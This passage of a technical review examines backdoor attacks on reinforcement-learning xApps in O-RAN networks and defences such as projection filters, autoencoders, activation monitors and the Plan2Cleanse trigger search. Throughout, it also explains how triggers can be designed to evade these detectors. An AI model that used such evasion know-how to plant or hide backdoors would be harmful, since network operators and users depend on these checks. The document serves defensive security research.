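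ORAN-DEFEND can fail if its calibration data already contains triggers. When 10% of the calibration observations contained BadRL's trigger, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero, because the SVD treated the trigger as part of normal traffic. An operator facing a dishonest vendor can probably collect clean data before the attacker activates any triggers, but this is harder if a compromised base station has been sending false KPIs all along.

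Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) demonstrated this weakness of linear projection in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, two years before Uddin and colleagues described it as previously uncharacterized. They repeated the Breakout test but replaced the white square with a less obvious trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The resulting pattern looks normal but is practically impossible under the game's rules. Projection did not restore the agent's performance, and changing the number of directions made little difference. The new part of the ORAN-DEFEND study is the energy fraction, which gives a rough idea of how much of a known trigger the filter would miss.

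An operator cannot calculate that fraction for an unknown trigger, but an attacker with similar traffic data can, and can then choose a trigger that mostly survives. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examines such "in-distribution" triggers in four environments, so the idea is already published.

### Why an autoencoder can do better

Uddin and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on clean data so that it would reconstruct a triggered observation as something closer to normal traffic. It compressed the 160 inputs to 24 numbers, only slightly more than the 20 directions the projection keeps, yet it recovered 95% to 100% of the loss. Projecting its output made little difference.

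Unlike a linear method, an autoencoder can learn patterns that are curved or have gaps. In the Colosseum recordings, for example, power headroom is always 0 or 31, and Lacava and colleagues used a value of 15 in one of their triggers. Clean data vary widely between 0 and 31, so a linear method is likely to keep that direction of variation and let 15 through. An autoencoder could learn that only the two end values occur and move 15 towards one of them. It could also learn which individually common values rarely occur together.

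These results make it more plausible that the autoencoder Lacava and colleagues left out of their slicing xApp would have weakened the trigger. But a vendor could train the autoencoder jointly with a poisoned policy to preserve the trigger, so the operator would have to train its own.

The autoencoder's results also come from triggers that were not designed to evade it. An attacker who trained a similar autoencoder could search for a trigger that it reconstructs faithfully. Such a trigger could survive the defense, just as one inside the safe subspace survives projection.

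Uddin and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell clean observations from triggered ones, using features such as ratios between KPIs and checks of physical consistency. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 against all four backdoors. A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples of both clean and triggered observations for training. The researchers tested it on episodes it had not seen, but these contained the same kind of trigger as the training data.

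An operator who already had labelled examples of the trigger would know that the xApp had a backdoor and could stop using it. The perfect score still shows that the KPIs contain enough information to expose these triggers. Training the classifier on three of the backdoors and testing it on the fourth would show whether it can detect a trigger it hasn't seen.

### Watching the policy instead of the measurements

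A trigger that looks normal in the KPIs may still cause unusual activity inside the policy's neural network. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Their trigger was a cross of lava squares. The backdoored agent completed about 95% of ordinary episodes, the same as a clean one.

The detector records the normal range of each neuron's activity in clean episodes, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts how many neurons fall outside their ranges and raises an alarm if the count is too high. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one.

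Those figures are somewhat optimistic. The detector learned its normal ranges from clean data alone, but the researchers tried nine combinations of ranges and 80 alarm thresholds, and reported the best result on data that included triggers. An operator with no triggered examples couldn't choose the settings this way. The detector also classifies whole episodes, while a slicing agent runs continuously and can starve a slice within a second. Finally, the detector needs access to the neurons, which a vendor that sells a sealed xApp may not provide.

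*PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also propose defences that work while the agent is running. Both address reinforcement learning agents in general.

There is little evidence from monitors built specifically for O-RAN. In *Hybxlstm*, Naim, Gelban and Badawy (2025) combine a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, with decision trees to protect O-RAN against what they call backdoor attacks. An earlier xApp by the same researchers looks for anomalies in past data using an autoencoder with long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Lacava and colleagues call this xApp promising but object that the study used only data from Internet of Things devices and did not clearly identify the attacks it tested. The results therefore do not show whether the xApp would detect a trigger sent to a slicing agent.

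Other O-RAN monitors deal with false reports or run-time perturbations instead of planted triggers. One such monitor, by Aizikovich and colleagues, might detect a trigger that made one cell's KPIs inconsistent with the rest of the network, but they tested it on a different attack.

### Running the filter on a near-real-time RIC

The projection is fast enough for any xApp. With 160 inputs and 20 directions, it takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision, which an ordinary processor completes in far less than 10 ms. Vyas and colleagues found that the same defence took several days on Breakout, longer than training the agent. But Breakout has 28,224 inputs, and the computation needed to find the directions grows with the cube of the number of inputs. With ORAN-DEFEND's 160 inputs, that step takes less than one five-millionth of the computation.

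The filter's position matters more than its speed. A filter on the E2 interface would miss a trigger that a malicious xApp later writes to the shared database. A filter between the database and the xApp that runs the policy would miss a trigger that this xApp's own code adds after reading the data. To catch both, the operator would have to extract the policy from the vendor's xApp and run it in the operator's own software, with the filter immediately before the neural network.

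The 20-step window may also prolong an attack that gets past the filter. If each step is one of the 250 ms records in the Colosseum dataset, a false report stays in the agent's input for five seconds. After the attacker stops, the agent could keep making harmful choices for part of that time.

Uddin and colleagues used only recorded data and left testing on a live RIC to future work. Their results do not show how the filter would cope with changes in traffic, such as when a stadium fills up or the operator adds a new service. Genuine new patterns could fall outside the old safe subspace, and the filter would then hide them from the agent.

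### Why TrojDRL worked here

Uddin and colleagues used TrojDRL to create a backdoor that worked on every triggered step. Lacava and colleagues could not get the attack's success rate above 1% on recordings from the same testbed, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lacava and colleagues | Uddin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 21 | 2 |
| Learning method | PPO | DQN |
| Poisoning | 0.5% to 25% of observations | Trigger in half of training episodes |
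| True reward | Up to 3 per step | About 0.004 per step on average |
| TrojDRL's success rate | Below 1% | 100% |

The last reward figure is the clean return of 0.17 divided by the combined weight of 50 discounted steps, which is about 39.5.

Offline training, which Lacava and colleagues suggested as one explanation, cannot be the whole explanation, because Uddin and colleagues also trained their agent on recordings. The number of actions remains a plausible cause. An agent with two actions tries the target action often and has only one alternative to reject. With 21 actions, the agent may rarely try the target action while the trigger is present, so it would rarely receive the attacker's reward.

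The size of the true rewards may matter as much. TrojDRL's fixed reward was small compared with the slicing xApp's later rewards. But in the two-action task, the average reward is so small that even the 0.12 penalty for a harmful action is about 30 times as large. TrojDRL's original fixed reward of 1 or −1 would easily outweigh the true rewards there.

The timing of the trigger could also have helped the attack. When an attacker poisons isolated steps, the genuine rewards that follow can count against the target action. If the trigger stays on for a whole episode and the attacker sets the reward at every step, no genuine rewards follow to count against it.

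The learning method probably contributed less, but it also favours the attacker. A DQN normally learns from each falsified step repeatedly through its replay buffer, so the step has more influence than it would under PPO.

None of these explanations has been tested directly. The easiest test would be to repeat the two-action experiment with the trigger in 1% of episodes instead of half, and then give the same agent 21 actions.

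## Searching a policy for hidden triggers before deployment: Plan2Cleanse

A filter on live telemetry has to catch a trigger when the attacker uses it. Before deployment, an operator could also run a third-party xApp's policy in a simulator and search for inputs that make it fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. In a simulated mobile network, it found even the least responsive backdoors in 73.5% of searches. However, the method needs a realistic simulator and can only find backdoors that do visible damage within a few steps.

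### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

If a random test contains the trigger with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent tests contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, 100,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of hitting the trigger. Raising that chance to 95% takes about $3/q$ tests, or three million. An xApp that decides every 10 ms makes three million decisions in a little over eight hours, so a long acceptance test might well hit such a trigger.

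The operator would still have to notice it. In the earlier PRB example, one triggered decision cuts the reward from 1.0 to 0.1, which lowers the average reward over 100,000 decisions by 0.000009. The attacker can also choose a pattern that ordinary traffic never produces. Then $q$ is zero, and no amount of recorded traffic will reveal the trigger.

A trigger can also be a sequence of events. Suppose the backdoor responds only when five consecutive signal readings from a phone each fall within a particular narrow range, and each reading has a 1% chance of doing so. Then $q$ is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, and a 95% chance of hitting the trigger takes 30 billion tests, or about nine and a half years at 10 ms each. Checking readings one at a time does not help either, because each is normal by itself.

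To recognise a sequence, the policy needs memory or a window of past KPIs, like the agent's 20-step window in the ORAN-DEFEND study. A policy that receives just the current KPIs could respond to a sequence only if the events left a trace in the network, such as a long queue.

### How the tree search works

In Plan2Cleanse, the defender plays the attacker's part in a simulator. At each step the defender chooses what a phone reports, then observes the policy's decision and the reward. This is black-box access, with no need for the policy's weights or training data. A sequence of reports $a_1,\ldots,a_T$ scores highly if the policy earns little reward $r_t$ while receiving it:

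$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right].$$

Monte Carlo tree search stores the sequences it has tried as a tree. Each branch is one report, and each node is the state of the network after the reports that lead to it. The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection: follow existing branches, favouring those that have hurt the policy most, to a node where the search can try something new.
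2. Expansion: add a new report at that node and simulate the policy's response.
3. Rollout: continue the simulation to a fixed depth, 10 steps in the mobile network, to estimate how much more damage follows.
4. Backup: update the scores of all the branches that led there, using

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow -r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

The backup keeps the best continuation instead of the average because a single damaging sequence can expose a backdoor, even if most sequences that start the same way are harmless.

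Expansion is difficult because a report can take any value in a continuous range. The search therefore divides the range into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one tried value than to any other. With probability $\omega$, the search draws the next value from the whole range, and otherwise it draws from the cell with the highest score.

Suppose a report lies between 0 and 1, a healthy policy earns 1.0 per step, and the search looks three steps ahead without discounting. It has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with scores of −3.0, −2.1 and −3.0. Only 0.5 did any damage, and its cell runs from 0.35 to 0.70. If the search then draws 0.6 from that cell and scores −1.2, the new best cell runs from 0.55 to 0.75. The search now samples mostly from this smaller cell, but its occasional draws from the whole range can still find a trigger elsewhere.

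The tree search only works if sequences close to the trigger already do some harm. This is often true of trained backdoors. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) found sequences that differed from the planted trigger and still made the agent fail. But an attacker can also write a backdoor that switches on abruptly directly into the weights, as Vyas and colleagues did with InfrectroRL. If every sequence scores the same until one matches the trigger exactly, a tree search has nothing to guide it and does little better than random testing. Chen and colleagues' threat model includes attacks on finished models, but they tested only backdoors planted through training.

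### The simulated network and its attacker

In the O-RAN experiment, the policy decides which cell serves each phone and how to allocate power. The attacker controls one phone, which activates the backdoor by sending a crafted series of physical-layer measurements. The defender can simulate different network conditions and make a phone behave in any way, but cannot inspect or change the policy.

Plan2Cleanse tests its search on ten policies backdoored with BackdooRL, a 2021 method that trains a network to imitate both a good policy and one that fails quickly. The training data mixed 2,000 normal episodes with 500 poisoned ones. During the search, a sequence counts as a trigger if the attacker's phone disrupts the connection of another phone whose signal had been stable.

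Chen and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if it rarely responds to its trigger. This definition does not depend on how unusual the trigger looks in the KPIs. They sort the backdoors into high, moderate and minimal responsiveness, but do not give the activation rates that separate the groups. A minimally responsive backdoor is less useful to the attacker, who may have to send the trigger many times before it works.

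### Detection rates and search cost

The main competing method, Guo and colleagues' PolicyCleanse, trains a probing policy that earns reward when the agent under test does badly. The probing policy acts for 10 to 40 steps, then stays still for 50 because a backdoored agent can take a while to fail. In simulated contests between robots, PolicyCleanse correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each setting after trying many random starting conditions. A full run took about six hours per agent.

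Chen and colleagues ran each method with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds for which each method found at least one trigger in the mobile network.

| Method | High responsiveness | Moderate | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| PolicyCleanse | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse's main gain of 61.4 percentage points is the difference between 73.5% and 12.1%. PolicyCleanse did slightly better than Plan2Cleanse on highly responsive backdoors. The slicing backdoor of Lacava and colleagues, which worked on about 91% of triggered inputs, is probably in that group, so Plan2Cleanse might have little advantage against the kind of backdoor an attacker would most want.

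The triggers were rare. By the formula above, random search's 1.5% success rate over 1,000 episodes means that about one random episode in 66,000 activated the backdoor.

An operator would reject an xApp if any search found a trigger, so success over several searches matters more than success with one seed. If searches were independent, three runs of Plan2Cleanse would find a minimally responsive backdoor with a probability of

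$$1-(1-0.735)^3 \approx 98\%.$$

PolicyCleanse would need 31 runs to match that if its runs were independent, in which case Plan2Cleanse mainly saves computation. But a backdoor that one search misses may be harder than average to find, so 31 may be too low. The success rate for this group had a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points and depended on where the phones were. With phones far from the base station, Plan2Cleanse succeeded in 72% of searches and PolicyCleanse in 40%. Close to the base station, strong normal signals masked the trigger's effect, and the two methods did about equally well.

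Chen and colleagues report the average number of simulation steps per trigger only for two robot contests. Plan2Cleanse needed 46 steps for a humanoid robot and 384 for a four-legged one, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The average of 46 is surprisingly low. It is equivalent to fewer than five sequences at the 10-step search depth, yet random search found a trigger for only 3% of seeds on the same task. The average may include many triggers found in quick succession after the first, in which case finding the first one would take more steps.

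### False alarms and ordinary weaknesses

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies in any of the test environments. In the robot contests, it raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes even when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. But they do not say how many clean policies they tested, and the noise test does not show whether Plan2Cleanse would mistake a genuine weakness in a clean policy for a trigger.

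Clean policies can have such weaknesses. The cell-assignment xApp that Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked had no backdoor, but false inputs cut its coverage rate by almost half. A search for low returns could find inputs like these, and they could be mistaken for a trigger. This depends partly on the rule for what counts as a trigger. Requiring a disrupted connection is fairly strict, while counting any large loss of throughput would catch more backdoors but also more ordinary weaknesses.

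To show that their search had found the planted triggers, Chen and colleagues measured how close the sequences it found were to the true trigger. In the mobile network, they were about 30% closer than sequences from a clean policy, which suggests that the search was in the right area, though the match was far from exact. An operator doesn't know the true trigger and so cannot make this comparison, but could replay the suspicious sequence on a policy trained in-house, as suggested earlier for suspicious KPI patterns. If only the vendor's policy fails, it may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The operator has reason to reject the xApp in either case, since a single phone could disrupt the service.

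### What the simulator has to reproduce

The search can only find triggers that the simulator can represent. Chen and colleagues used mobile-env, which *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) describes as an open, lightweight simulator of a cellular network. They describe no RIC or E2 interface in their set-up, so the experiment covers the type of decision an xApp makes but not the platform it runs on.

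These simulations can be quite simple. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses a version of mobile-env with three phones and three base stations. The observation for each phone is 13 numbers, which cover its connections, signal quality and service quality, as well as the load and service quality of each base station. Power headroom is not included, so a trigger that used it, like one of those on the Colosseum testbed, could not occur in this simulation.

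If the simulator models the network's behaviour inaccurately, a backdoor might do no harm in simulation but a lot in the real network, or the search might report a failure that would never happen in practice. Chen and colleagues argue that short simulations tolerate moderate inaccuracies, but they tested only errors in the reward.

The operator also has to decide which inputs the attacker might control. A search over one phone's reports would miss a trigger that a malicious xApp writes to the shared database. Searching over every KPI would cover that case but greatly increase the number of possible sequences.

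In Atari games, the published method looks for triggers in a single observation by hiding one square of the image at a time and checking whether the agent's action changes. This can only locate a trigger that is already in the image, so the defender needs observations from an attack in progress. An operator testing an xApp before deployment would not normally have these. For numerical KPIs, the operator could instead run the sequence search with a depth of one step.

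An attacker who knows about the search can also make the backdoor work slowly. Guo and colleagues built such a backdoor by repeatedly retraining the agent until PolicyCleanse no longer detected it. The agent then took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. A slow loss of resources might still suit an attacker on a mobile network better than a sudden failure. Chen and colleagues do not report testing Plan2Cleanse against an attacker who adapts this way. A search depth of 10 steps could miss damage that builds up over hundreds of steps.

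Some harmful behaviour may not lower the reward at all. *BehaviorGuard* points out that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. For instance, if a slicing policy's reward counted only total throughput, a trigger that moved capacity from one customer to another might leave the reward unchanged. To catch this, the operator would have to score each customer's service separately.

### Replanning when a known trigger appears

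Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy at run time without retraining it. It stores the Voronoi cells of the triggers it has found. When a live report falls into one of these cells, the method simulates the policy's intended action and several variations, then carries out the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, the policy acts as usual.

In the mobile network, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s, at least 95% of the clean policy's 12.1 GB/s, even with moderately and minimally responsive backdoors. The unit is probably a mistake, because 12.1 gigabytes per second is about 97 gigabits per second, but a wrong unit would not affect the percentage.

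Results in the robot contests were mixed. Replanning raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. Removing a backdoor should not make an agent better than a clean one, so part of this gain probably comes from letting the agent plan ahead in a simulator. For the four-legged robot, replanning reached a win rate of only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse's retraining.

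Each replanning step in the mobile network took 26.1 ms on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Chen and colleagues consider this well within the near-real-time range of 10 ms to 1 s. Replanning would still be too slow for an xApp that decides every 10 ms, and a larger network would take longer to simulate. The simulator also has to start from the real network's current state, including that of users not involved in the attack. Replanning does not protect against a trigger that the search missed.

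PolicyCleanse's repair avoids the delay because it changes the policy itself. It takes episodes in which the agent failed, replaces the harmful actions with better ones, and retrains the agent on the corrected episodes along with normal ones. This took Guo and colleagues about two hours per agent. The repair requires access to the agent's weights, although detection requires only queries to the agent and a simulator.

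### Triggers made of normal-looking events

Unlike a telemetry filter, a search that evaluates sequences by their consequences can catch a trigger even if it looks normal. Ashcraft and Karra introduced such "in-distribution" triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) and suspected that they would be harder to detect. In 2024, Vyas and colleagues defined them as conditions that fit the range of data the agent expects but almost never occur unless an attacker creates them, like the missing tile in their Breakout test.

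The activation detector described in the section on ORAN-DEFEND needs the policy's weights and many clean episodes (10,000 in the reported test). It works only while the policy is running, so it cannot check an xApp for backdoors before deployment.

The detector may also miss a backdoor that uses very few neurons. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each neuron is outside its normal range about 4% of the time even without a trigger, so in a network of 256 neurons, about ten are outside their range at any moment. InfrectroRL's switch uses one neuron per layer and could go unnoticed among them. An operator with access to the weights could look for neurons that never respond to clean data and test what happens when they activate.

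Two newer run-time detectors need less access. *PolicyGuard* uses only the policy's inputs and actions. It fits a statistical model to clean behaviour and flags steps where the model's uncertainty is unusually high. Its average AUROC was about 0.86 for both types of attack tested. In the same study, PolicyCleanse did little better than chance against backdoors described as "hard-coded", which is another reason not to rely on a search alone.

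BehaviorGuard uses the probability the policy assigns to each action and statistics from clean runs. It relies on the observation that backdoor training shifts these probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. If that holds for slicing policies, an operator could test an xApp before deployment without finding its trigger. The published threshold flags about 5% of clean runs by design, so a single alarm would be weak evidence. The operator would also need a trustworthy policy for comparison and access to the action probabilities, which an xApp that outputs only its chosen allocation would not provide.
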